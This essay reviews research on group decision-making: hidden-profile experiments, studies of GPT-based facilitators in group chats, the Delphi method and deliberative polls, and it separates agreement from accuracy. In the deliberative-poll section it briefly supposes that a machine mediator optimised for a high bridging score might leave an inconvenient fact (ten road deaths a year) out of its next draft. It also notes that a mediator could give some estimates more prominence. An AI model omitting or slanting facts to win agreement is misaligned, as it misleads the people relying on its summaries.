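In the experiment, students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Of the 18 groups whose members had all read everything, 83% chose the best candidate, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups whose members had each read only some of the facts. Discussion tended to strengthen the initial bias. In the groups whose facts made candidate B look best, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. In 52 of the 56 groups, the winner began the discussion with the most supporters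 or tied for the most.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod later combined 65 hidden-profile studies and found that groups whose facts were scattered among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the facts (cited in Sharika, Thaikkandi and colleagues, 2024, *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*). In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the ratio was about four and a half. Paying people doesn't seem to solve the problem. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each fact an explicit rating and offered money for finding the best option, but their groups still did worse than random guessing.

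Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. A fact that several people know has several chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all three members comes up with probability

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66,

while a fact known to only one has a probability of 0.3. For the facts in the table, we should then expect the group to mention about 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 facts in favour of A and 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 in favour of B. The discussion would slightly favour the worse option even if everyone picked what to mention at random.

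But people tend to mention facts that support the preference they already hold. Stasser and Titus suggest that they remember these facts more easily and feel that the others expect them to argue for their preference. People also judge new facts by that preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003), participants read partial information about job candidates and then the record of a discussion that included every fact. They still hardly ever identified the best candidate.

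Early agreement can make this worse, since a group with a clear favourite has little reason to keep looking. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that groups make worse decisions when members know one another's preferences. A mediator that starts by showing everyone the group's preferences could therefore do harm, even if its figures are correct.

Groups can still benefit from bringing out scattered facts. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that share more information perform better. This is a correlation, so something else might cause teams both to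 share more and to perform better.

### Real dissent and devil's advocates

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help groups that might otherwise agree too early. In some groups, they gave half the members facts that favoured B and the other half facts that favoured C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups in which everyone's facts favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, however, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) found that groups whose members disagreed at the start were more likely to choose the best candidate, even when none of them had initially preferred that candidate.

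A group that already agrees can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the option it favours. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes an experiment in which groups with devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find.

A devil's advocate may be less useful than a group member who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in 2001 and found that real dissenters prompted more and better ideas. This fits Beatty and Moore's view that serious criticism has to come from people who are committed to it. But Nemeth's team measured the ideas people produced, not whether a group reached a correct decision.

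### An AI facilitator without the answer

A language model can summarise, draw out quiet members and play devil's advocate in the same conversation. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 138 groups of three strangers recruited online. Each group had to pick the best of three candidates for a faculty job, and the right choice was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

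Each candidate had ten ratings. All three members could see four of them, and each member could also see two that the others couldn't. Candidate A had four exceptional ratings in all, and B and C had three each, but A looked best on one member's sheet, B on another's and C on the third's. After at least five minutes of text chat, the members voted separately. Each received a bonus of $1.50 if all three had chosen A.

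The facilitator ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment:

- **A summary** of the ratings mentioned so far, which scored higher when members were discussing several things at once or repeating themselves.
- **A nudge** to a member who had contributed little.
- **A devil's advocate message** making the case for another candidate, which scored higher when the group was agreeing quickly without considering alternatives.

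The model wrote that kind of message if the highest score was above 70. In 46 groups it wrote to everyone, in another 46 each member had a private facilitator, and the remaining 46 had no facilitator.

The model had no access to the ratings until somebody mentioned them, so it couldn't steer the group towards A on purpose. But its instructions named the topics on which members held private ratings, such as teaching and funding, and so indicated what kinds of facts might be missing. A mediator in a real dispute would rarely know this.

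Without a facilitator, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 56.5% with either kind of facilitator. Consensus messages, in which members agreed with a choice, also rose by 57% with private facilitators and 59% with a shared one, after adjusting for how much each group talked.

These results leave open whether groups also agreed on the wrong candidate more often. Córdova and colleagues don't give that number, but we can work it out from their other results. They calculate that the odds of a unanimous vote, right or wrong, were 4.11 times as high with private facilitators as with none, and 4.75 times as high with a shared one. With 46 groups in each condition, those ratios and their confidence intervals fit 23 unanimous groups without a facilitator, 37 with private facilitators and 38 with a shared one:

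(37/9) ÷ (23/23) ≈ 4.11 and (38/8) ÷ (23/23) = 4.75.

Subtracting the groups that were unanimously right leaves those that were unanimously wrong.

| Outcome | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 (17%) | 11 (24%) | 12 (26%) |
| Split vote | 23 (50%) | 9 (20%) | 8 (17%) |

Unanimous wrong choices also rose, but an increase this large could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3). Of the unanimous groups, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one, so someone who knew only that a group was unanimous should have trusted it about equally in either case.

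Most of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from groups agreeing more often, without their agreement becoming more reliable. If the facilitators had raised the number of unanimous groups and 65% of those had still been right, we would expect about 24 or 25 correct groups in each facilitated condition, and each had 26. This is still encouraging, because a facilitator that hurried people towards a shared answer might have made unanimity less reliable. But the main measure counts a group as correct only if all three members choose the right candidate, so it combines agreement with accuracy. Comparing individual votes would show how many more people chose correctly.

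The facilitators also don't seem to have worked only by bringing out facts. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings for A, versus 1.7 without one. With private facilitators the average was 1.9, not clearly different from 1.7, although these groups repeated ratings that everyone already had about half as often.

Córdova and colleagues also counted the members who, by the end of the discussion, had seen enough ratings for A to come out ahead. All three members had in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one. The privately facilitated groups were therefore right more often without being better informed by this measure. In 15 of their 26 correct decisions, at most one member had seen enough to justify the choice. The others may have trusted that member's count, which is reasonable among colleagues but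 could just as easily lead a group to accept a confident member's mistake.

Participants rated the shared facilitator higher than the private one on seven of eight survey questions, but 26 groups answered correctly with each, so the ratings were a poor guide to how much a facilitator helped.

### More facts without better decisions

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with a less encouraging result. They gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host an international sporting event. Eldoron was the best choice, with a score of 6 (advantages minus disadvantages), compared with 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But each member's information sheet listed only some of these facts and made Myloria look best.

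Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message asking them to share what they knew. Others had a human facilitator, another participant rather than a professional. The rest had an AI facilitator that used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The facilitator posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it. Its instructions were to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

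The AI facilitator did get people talking. It often called on quiet members by name, and its groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of its groups, against 39% of groups without help. These groups did not choose better, however:

| Type of help | Groups that chose the best city |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| One message | 21% |
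| Human facilitator | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 23% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. With about 70 groups in each condition, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the AI facilitator runs from a loss of 23 percentage points to a gain of 6. The interval is wide, but it excludes a gain close to the 24 points that Córdova and colleagues found.

Many groups had the facts they needed and didn't use them. Alsobay and colleagues quote the researcher Alan Dennis on this problem: "you can lead a group to information, but you can't make it think." If the AI-facilitated groups had decided by adding up the advantages and disadvantages they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron. Across the experiment, groups' choices were nearly twice as sensitive to facts about Myloria, the initial favourite, as to facts about Eldoron.

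Agreement did not indicate success either. In 254 of the 281 groups, every member reported the same group decision, but only about a quarter of all groups had chosen Eldoron. Some members may have privately doubted the decision they reported. Participants generally thought they had done well, and more than three-quarters said they would repeat the task with the same group.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results:

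| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' own facts | All favoured the same wrong option | Each favoured a different option, one of them right |
| Identifying the best option | Weigh advantages and disadvantages | Count exceptional ratings |
| AI messages | Every 90 seconds | When they seemed useful |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
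| Bonus for the right answer | No | Yes, if unanimous |
| Counted as success | Most members reported the best option | All members voted for the best option |

Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator did better because it targeted known causes of failure and chose when to intervene. That may be right, but their task was also easier in one important respect, because no wrong option began with a lead. One member of every group started with evidence for the right candidate, and the others already disagreed with each other. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, the seven groups that succeeded when facts were scattered among members all happened to include at least two people who already preferred the best candidate. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing both facilitators on both tasks.

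Alsobay and colleagues propose that a facilitator should also help with the decision itself. It could pause the discussion occasionally so that members can review their progress, or have them rank the options. They also suggest adapting the Delphi method, in which people give their judgments anonymously over several rounds.

The experiments suggest that agreement and accuracy can rise together when a facilitator brings out facts and challenges early favourites, but that bringing out facts alone may not be enough. In both, the researchers instructed the model to improve the discussion. They did not train it to produce agreement or win the group's approval, so the results don't show how a mediator trained that way would behave.

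The participants also had little reason to mislead one another, because they were strangers in a short text chat and had no stake in which candidate or city won. But residents arguing about a speed limit may withhold a fact because it helps the other side, and a polite nudge might not get them to share it.

Participants in Córdova and colleagues' study also knew that their task had a right answer and how to recognise it. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, suggest that people may overlook fewer scattered facts when they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. Many political questions have no such answer, and even when a factual premise can be checked, the two sides may not accept the same test.

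The bonus also complicates the result because it went only to groups that were unanimously right. A member who was alone in voting for A earned nothing extra, so anyone who was unsure had a reason to join the others in case they were right. All three conditions had the same bonus, so it alone can't explain the difference between them, but the facilitators might produce less agreement among people who gain something by holding out.

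## Accuracy and agreement in the Delphi method

Alsobay and colleagues suggest that AI facilitators borrow from the Delphi method, which researchers have studied for decades. In a Delphi study, people answer the same question separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. Researchers have often used questions with known numerical answers, so they can separately measure how far people move towards one another and how far they move towards the truth.

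The method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that did much of this work for the US Air Force. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wanted "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts, a phrase that treats reliability and consensus as a single goal. A typical study has four steps:

1. Panellists answer alone, usually on a questionnaire, and nobody learns who gave which answer.
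2. The organiser sends everyone a summary, such as the median and the quartiles (the values that mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers).
3. Panellists answer again. In the version that Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes, there are four questionnaires in all, and the organiser invites anyone outside the middle half of the answers to defend or reconsider theirs.
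4. The organiser calculates a group answer, usually the median of the last round.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes these features as remedies for the failings of committees. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people, the controlled summary cuts out irrelevant talk, and a statistical answer relieves the pressure to agree, since the group can take a median without agreeing. But Helmer-Hirschberg's third step still puts more pressure on people with extreme answers, who have to defend them, while people near the median can just repeat theirs, regardless of who is right.

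### RAND's almanac questions

In 1968, Dalkey's team tested the method on students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The team asked them questions they couldn't answer from memory but could make an informed guess about, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965.

The students' answers moved clearly towards the group's median after feedback, although a wide range remained. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that in most cases the spread shrank with every round. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80. It improved on 64% of the questions where it changed, but on only 40% of all questions.

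Thinking again did not by itself make answers more accurate. In two experiments where students gave second answers without seeing a summary, the median improved on 13 questions and got worse on 16.

Dalkey concluded that there was "too much convergence", because accuracy improved little compared with how much the spread of answers shrank. The distance of a student's answer from the group's median strongly predicted how far the student would move. Distance from the true answer had a much smaller effect.

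Before feedback, agreement was a useful sign of accuracy. The more scattered the first answers were, the further the median was from the truth on average, though the relationship was loose for individual questions (a correlation of 0.26). After feedback, the median's error was larger relative to the remaining spread. The same amount of agreement was therefore weaker evidence of accuracy once people had seen one another's answers, as we would expect from Condorcet's requirement that voters err independently.

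Agreement was also a better sign of accuracy when people thought they knew something about the subject. Among the questions with the narrowest spread of first answers, the median was typically off by about 15% when students rated their own competence at an average of 3 or more out of 5, and by a factor of about two when the average was between 2 and 3. Some of these categories contained few questions, however. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that spread and self-ratings were both better guides to accuracy for short-range predictions than for almanac questions.

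### How five people can converge on the wrong number

Suppose five people estimate the number of road deaths in a region last year. The true number is 80. After the first round, they all learn that the median estimate is 50.

| | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 42 |
| B | 30 | 48 |
| C | 50 | 52 |
| D | 70 | 56 |
| E | 90 | 62 |
| **Median** | 50 | 52 |
| **Range** | 80 | 20 |
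| **Error of the median** | 30 | 28 |

The range has shrunk by three-quarters, but the median is only 2 closer to the truth. D and E, who began as the most accurate, have both become less accurate. The first estimates fell on both sides of the true number, while the second are all too low. An official who saw only the second round might conclude that there couldn't have been more than 62 deaths.

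The members have still become more accurate on average, mainly because A and B have given up very poor estimates. A piece of algebra called the diversity prediction theorem relates their errors to the group's:

(error of the mean)² = average of (individual error)² − variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean, which equals the median in this example. The equation gives 900 = 1,700 − 800 for the first round and, after rounding, 784 = 830 − 46 for the second. The members' average squared error halved, but the group's squared error fell by only 13%. If everyone had moved to exactly 50, the members' average squared error would have dropped to 900 and the group's would have stayed the same.

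Feedback can improve a group's answer partly because some people ignore it. Dalkey found that students who kept their first answers tended to have started out more accurate than students who changed theirs. Suppose the correct answer to a question about road deaths is 80. Two people answer 80 and keep that answer, while three others answer 40, so the mean is 56. If the three move up to 56, the new mean is about 66, which is closer to 80 even though nobody has learned a new fact about road deaths.

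This accounted for only part of the improvement in Dalkey's experiments. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* builds on a similar idea, using differences in how people respond to influence to improve the group's estimate. This approach might work badly in a political dispute, where people can be stubborn because they know more or because the answer matters to their side.

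### Delphi against other methods

RAND also published one of the method's harshest critics. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and "scientifically unvalidated". He advised against using it until experiments had established its principles, except possibly as an informal aid to thinking.

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with ordinary interacting groups and with statistical groups, in which researchers combine people's separate judgments without any feedback.

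| Delphi compared with | Studies favouring Delphi | Studies favouring the alternative | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical groups | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Interacting groups | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The tally favours Delphi but doesn't show how much more accurate it was. Rowe and Wright also found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured procedures. They warn that the typical laboratory version differs from the original idea of Delphi in ways researchers have not controlled, including the panellists' expertise and the feedback they get. They think a Delphi run to ideal specifications might do better.

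A later experiment found less of an advantage for Delphi. *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) gave 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi did better than face-to-face meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The task also didn't require people to pool scattered facts, as a hidden profile does, so discussion had less opportunity to improve accuracy.

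### The majority and the better informed

A Delphi panel becomes more accurate when people with wrong answers change them more often than people with right ones. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, tested whether this happens. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no forecasting questions, including whether Putin would send troops into another country's territory. Participants gave a reason for each answer and then read between 6 and 18 other answers with reasons, which the researchers had prepared from an earlier exercise. Two-thirds of these answers disagreed with the participant's own, whichever answer that was.

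Even so, people changed just over one answer in ten at most. Changes for the better were about as common as changes for the worse. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, but those who had been less confident did not.

The result is slightly more encouraging than it looks, because on most questions more people began with the right answer than the wrong one. Suppose 65 people out of 100 start out right, and five change in each direction. Then 14% of those who were wrong correct themselves, while only 8% of those who were right are misled. Perhaps the reasons for the right answers were better, or some of the wrong answers were guesses that people gave up easily. Also, the majority in the experiment always disagreed with the participant, which made it useless as a guide. In a real panel, most people would have been right about most of these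 questions, and following the majority would have helped.

People have conformed more in other tasks. In a multiple-choice variant of Delphi, *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence even though participants saw only a summary of the group's answers.

### What reasons add to numbers

Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, think the best way to guide panellists towards the truth is to collect detailed reasons and feed them back. In the road deaths example, A learns from the median only that others gave higher numbers. If E explained that the police had already counted 75 deaths by November, A would have something to check, and D would have a reason not to move down.

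The evidence that sharing reasons improves accuracy is mixed. Dalkey asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group's answers to explain them, then gave everyone a summary of the explanations. These groups improved no more than a control group that saw only numbers. But the students were working from memory, so the explanations mostly added opinion. Dalkey thought hard information might be more useful. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports that in a 1974 experiment by Best, a Delphi group that received reasons as well as statistics was more accurate than one that received only statistics.

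Gürçay and colleagues asked students in groups of 8 to 10 to estimate 16 quantities. The students saw one another's first estimates and confidence ratings, discussed each question in a text chat for 90 seconds, and then answered again separately. Individual estimates became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, compared with none when students worked alone. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the reasons students gave in the chat, because they also saw one another's numbers.

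Agreement also grew on some questions where accuracy did not. The spread of answers shrank significantly on 14 questions when the researchers paid students for the group's accuracy, and on 13 when they paid for individual accuracy. When students estimated the share of Americans who have a pet, their typical error was 23 percentage points before the discussion and 23 or 25 points afterwards, depending on the payment scheme.

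Reasons can also make people accept a claim without making it more likely to be true. Bolger and colleagues cite an experiment by Von Swol and Sniezek in which reasons greatly increased people's acceptance of advice. An organiser who uses a language model to write the feedback would therefore need to check the facts in it.

### Does seeing other people's estimates help?

Gürçay and colleagues were responding to *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), which reports an experiment in Zurich. In groups of 12, 144 students answered six questions about geography and crime five times each, earning money for every close estimate. Between rounds they saw the group's mean for two of the questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the rest. Both kinds of feedback greatly reduced the spread of estimates but did not significantly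 reduce the group's error. The students nevertheless became more confident.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different errors. Gürçay and colleagues' figure of 12 questions out of 16 is about the error of individual estimates, while Lorenz and colleagues looked at the error of the group's combined estimate. As in the road deaths example, individual errors can fall a lot just because people move towards the middle.

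In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people to estimate quantities such as the calories in food. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralised network, where influence is spread evenly, a centralised network, where a central person influences many others, or a control condition. They found that influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks. In centralised networks, it made the estimates less accurate (Northwestern University, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*). Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds.

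Centralisation can't explain the Zurich result, because those students all saw the same mean or the same 12 estimates, so nobody had a privileged position. The feedback itself is a more likely explanation. The students' first estimates of the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006 had a mean of 838, because a few students guessed far too high. The median was 170 and the true number was 198. Across all the questions, the mean was closer to the truth than a student's own first estimate only 21% of the time.

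Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme guesses. The geometric mean of all the first estimates was too low on every question, so the inflated feedback tended to push it in the right direction, and the groups' error fell slightly. Each condition covered only 24 combinations of group and question, so a modest improvement might not have reached statistical significance.

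*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence depends on the network and the first estimates together. For example, if one member of the road deaths group is so influential that everyone adopts that person's answer, the group's error falls from 30 to 10 when that member is D or E, but rises to 70 when it is A. Whether averaging beats following one person depends on how the estimates are distributed around the truth. The format of the feedback may matter less. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) found comparable gains in accuracy whether people saw all the estimates or an average.

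A machine mediator that writes the summary between rounds is always at the centre of the network. The members can still influence one another equally if it reports their estimates faithfully, but if it gives some estimates more prominence, it can have the same effect as a dominant member.

### When to stop

An organiser also has to decide when to end a Delphi study. A 2014 review, whose abstract appears in *Sample records for delphi consensus study*, found 98 Delphi studies that set out to assess consensus. Of these, 72 defined consensus, most often as a percentage of panellists who agreed, and the median threshold was 75%. In 86 studies the researchers concluded that the panel had reached consensus, but only 42 of those had set a threshold in advance. Seventy studies stopped after a set number of rounds, while 23 based the decision to stop on whether the panel had reached consensus.

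If the road deaths panel stops as soon as its estimates fall within a range of 20, it will finish after two rounds with a median that is off by 28. A panel whose members had all come close to 80 would stop under the same rule. Every panel that finishes has agreed, so we can't use that agreement to identify which panels were right. More rounds don't necessarily improve accuracy, because in one of Dalkey's experiments the answers were most accurate in the second of four rounds and got worse after that.

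Bolger and colleagues describe another common practice, stopping when answers hardly change between rounds. A panel split between estimates of 20 and 90 could then finish still split, and the organiser could report both figures. Panellists might still settle on a wrong number, but the rule doesn't require them to agree. Publishing the first-round answers with the last would also show how much agreement existed before the feedback.

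Continuing a Delphi study until participants agree is hardest to justify when the question is about values. Dalkey mentions some evidence that people's answers hardly converge after feedback when they are expressing personal value judgments. An organiser who required 75% agreement would have to keep asking until enough people gave way or stopped replying, and either could count as consensus.

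## What people learn in deliberative polls

If a Delphi organiser keeps asking until the panel agrees, the agreement doesn't show whether anyone has learned anything. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, devised a method that avoids this problem. In a deliberative poll, people read, talk and question experts for several days, but nobody asks them to agree. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, explain that an ordinary poll shows what the public thinks about an issue, however little it knows. The purpose of a deliberative poll is to show what the public would think if it had more information and had thought harder. A typical one has five steps:

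1. The organisers question a random sample of the public about the issue and invite them to an event, usually over a weekend.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, which the organisers form at random. A moderator makes sure that competing arguments get a hearing.
4. They put their questions to panels of experts and politicians who disagree with one another.
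5. They privately answer the original questionnaire again.

The facts in the briefing strongly influence what people can learn. For America in One Room, a 2019 poll of American voters, experts with opposing views and a nonpartisan committee checked the materials for balance and accuracy (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). This is a kind of cross-group approval, given before the discussion begins by people who know the subject. An expert who opposes a higher minimum wage has the motive and the knowledge to catch a mistake in the case for it, but an error that experts on both sides share would still get through.

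### Why there is no group statement

Citizens' juries and consensus conferences also bring ordinary people together to discuss policy, but they aim for a shared recommendation. Fishkin and colleagues leave this step out so that people can answer "free of social pressure to go along with the crowd". If participants have come to agree, their private answers will still show it.

Deliberative polls let researchers measure learning and agreement separately. Suppose that after a weekend discussing speed limits, every participant knows that a lower limit would prevent about ten deaths a year, but half still oppose it because they put more weight on travel time. A deliberative poll would record that people had learned the fact and still disagreed. A machine mediator optimized for a high bridging score would get a low score for this outcome, and might leave the ten deaths out of its next draft.

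Participants spend days with the same dozen or so people, who may influence them even without a group vote. Luskin and colleagues tracked opinions on five topics in the 20 small groups at the first deliberative poll. Members' views moved closer together in 53 of the 100 combinations of group and topic, and further apart in the rest. *Deliberative Distortions?* examines 2,601 such combinations from 21 polls and finds that groups did not routinely or strongly become more uniform, become more extreme, or come to be dominated by some of their members.

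### The British crime poll

That first poll took place in Manchester in April 1994, when 301 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. Before and after, they judged whether eight statements were true or false. Four were about the legal system:

| Statement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe (true) | 50% | 80% |
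| Britain has more prisoners with life sentences than all other European Community countries combined (true) | 20% | 58% |
| A local magistrates' court can hold a jury trial (false) | 58% | 68% |
| British courts can sentence a murderer to death (false) | 85% | 80% |
| **Average** | 53% | 71% |

Scores did not improve on the other four statements, which were about politics in general, such as the number of members of parliament. People therefore seem to have learned the material the event covered, rather than just getting better at the quiz.

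Nearly all the improvement comes from the two statements about prisoners. The average for the other two rose by only about 2 percentage points. Both facts about prisoners suggest that Britain already relied heavily on prison, and participants' average support for sending more offenders there fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. Their views became more accurate in the sense that they were right about these facts. But if the organisers had emphasised other true facts, opinion might have moved the other way.

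The quiz also could not test everything people came to believe. Participants became less likely to think that reducing unemployment and poverty was an effective way to fight crime. Luskin and colleagues, who watched the event, recall that people often talked about criminals who were well off and poor people who obeyed the law. Such stories are weak evidence about the causes of crime. Nobody tested whether participants' views on this factual question had become more accurate.

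### How to tell whether people have learned

Unlike the 1994 poll, America in One Room had a control group, made up of 844 similar people who answered the same questions twice without attending. The event brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers' summary, *America in One Room*, reports that participants' scores on seven factual questions rose from 46% to 60%. The control group's scores rose by only 1 point over the same period, so neither the news nor taking the quiz twice is likely to explain the gain.

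A rise of 14 points on seven questions means that participants got about one more question right on average. The organisers chose the questions from the topics discussed, which included the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax on capital gains. This made the quiz a fair test of whether people absorbed what they heard, but a poor measure of how much they knew about the 47 proposals on the agenda. The quiz could also miss new mistakes, because someone who left Dallas with a false idea about trade would lose points only if one of the seven questions covered it.

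The measured gain also depends on which questions researchers count. Luskin and colleagues dropped one of their eight because it was confusing. It asked whether a person could be on the electoral register in two places, which is legal, although nobody may vote twice in the same election. Scores rose by 9.7 points across the remaining seven questions. Including the dropped question as originally marked would have reduced the rise to 7.9 points but left the conclusion unchanged.

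Scores can also rise because participants guess more. In the British quiz, "don't know" counted as a wrong answer. Suppose 40% of participants answer "don't know" to a true-or-false question before the event, and half of them feel confident enough to guess afterwards. About half of those guesses will be right, so the share of correct answers will rise by 10 percentage points even if nobody has learned the answer. Luskin and colleagues tried deducting points for wrong answers but not for "don't know", and found that this made very little difference.

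A control group does not fully solve the problem of repeated testing. Participants who see a question in the first quiz may listen for the answer over the weekend, which a control group that stays at home cannot do. To measure this effect, organisers could give some participants only the final quiz.

People who attend are also not quite typical. About a third of the 869 people interviewed for the British poll went to Manchester, and they already knew somewhat more than the rest. For example, 20% of them knew about the life sentences, compared with 13% of those who did not go. Luskin and colleagues point out that participants therefore had less to learn. But people willing to give up a weekend for politics may also be unusually keen to learn, and the same could be true of the voters who travelled to Dallas.

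### Does learning change people's minds?

Luskin and colleagues argue that learning was part of the reason opinions changed in Manchester. They combined seven quiz questions into a knowledge score K, which ran from 0 to 1, and combined the answers on policy into five opinion scales, also from 0 to 1. They then estimated a, b and c in the equation

change in opinion = a + b × K + c × (own first opinion − average first opinion of the rest of the group).

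On four of the five scales, people who knew more at the end had moved further in the direction of the overall shift. Someone who answered every knowledge question correctly had moved about 7 to 10% of the scale further than someone who answered none correctly. On the fifth scale, about social causes of crime such as poor discipline in schools, knowledge made no difference. In a second version of the equation, which separated members' own opinions from those of their group, the group had a smaller effect. Being in the group with the highest average instead of the lowest moved a member by about 4% of the scale.

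But K measures what people knew at the end, not how much they had learned. Luskin and colleagues chose it because someone who starts with seven right answers can't improve on a seven-question quiz, even though well-informed people probably learn the most. But they add in a footnote that what people knew before the event predicts changes of opinion essentially as well as K does, and that they prefer the later score for "theoretical/rhetorical reasons". So the result may only show that well-informed people respond more to a weekend of argument, perhaps because they find it easier to follow.

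Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, object that analyses had focused almost entirely on shifts in overall support for policies and paid little attention to whether each person's opinions became more consistent with one another. Checking for greater consistency could help distinguish learning from other influences. For example, if people have learned that prison often fails to reform offenders, those who accept this should be the ones who want to send fewer people there.

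Participants in EuroPolis, a three-day poll held before the 2009 European elections, became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the European Union compared with a control group. One analysis tested five possible explanations for these changes, including greater political knowledge and pressure to conform, and found none satisfactory. Smets and Isernia, using the same data, found that people's existing dispositions played a larger part in their changes of opinion than a purely deliberative account would suggest.

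In America in One Room, both knowledge and agreement increased, although nobody had asked participants to agree. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals, and that their average positions moved significantly closer together on 20 of these. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. Among Democrats, support for a government bond for every newborn child fell by 40 points. A seven-question quiz can't show which facts, if any, led to these changes. The organisers' summary suggests that Democrats became less supportive of a $15 minimum wage "perhaps" because they realised its effects would vary from place to place, but this is a guess.

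Ten months later, the participants' opinions had largely returned to where they started, and compared with the control group, the lasting effect on policy views seems to have been negligible. Fishkin and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because the poll is meant to show what people think while the arguments are fresh. But it means the agreement depended on conditions that ended with the weekend.

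### Reading, talking and looking forward to it

If people do learn in a deliberative poll, it is hard to say whether they learn from the briefing, the small groups, the experts or dinner with other participants. Luskin and colleagues note that many participants start to follow the news and talk to their families about the issue weeks before the event, once they know they will be discussing it and may appear on television.

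Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, tried to separate these influences at a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, on expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. They randomly assigned half the participants to discuss revenue sharing first and the other half to start with the airport. Halfway through, each group had discussed only one issue, although everyone had been able to prepare for both. The 2021 study by Fishkin and colleagues cites this experiment and one other as evidence that people who receive only information change their opinions little or not at all.

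However, that evidence is about opinions. People can learn a fact from a booklet without changing their minds about the policy, so reading may still account for much of what they learn.

### A common statement or a secret ballot

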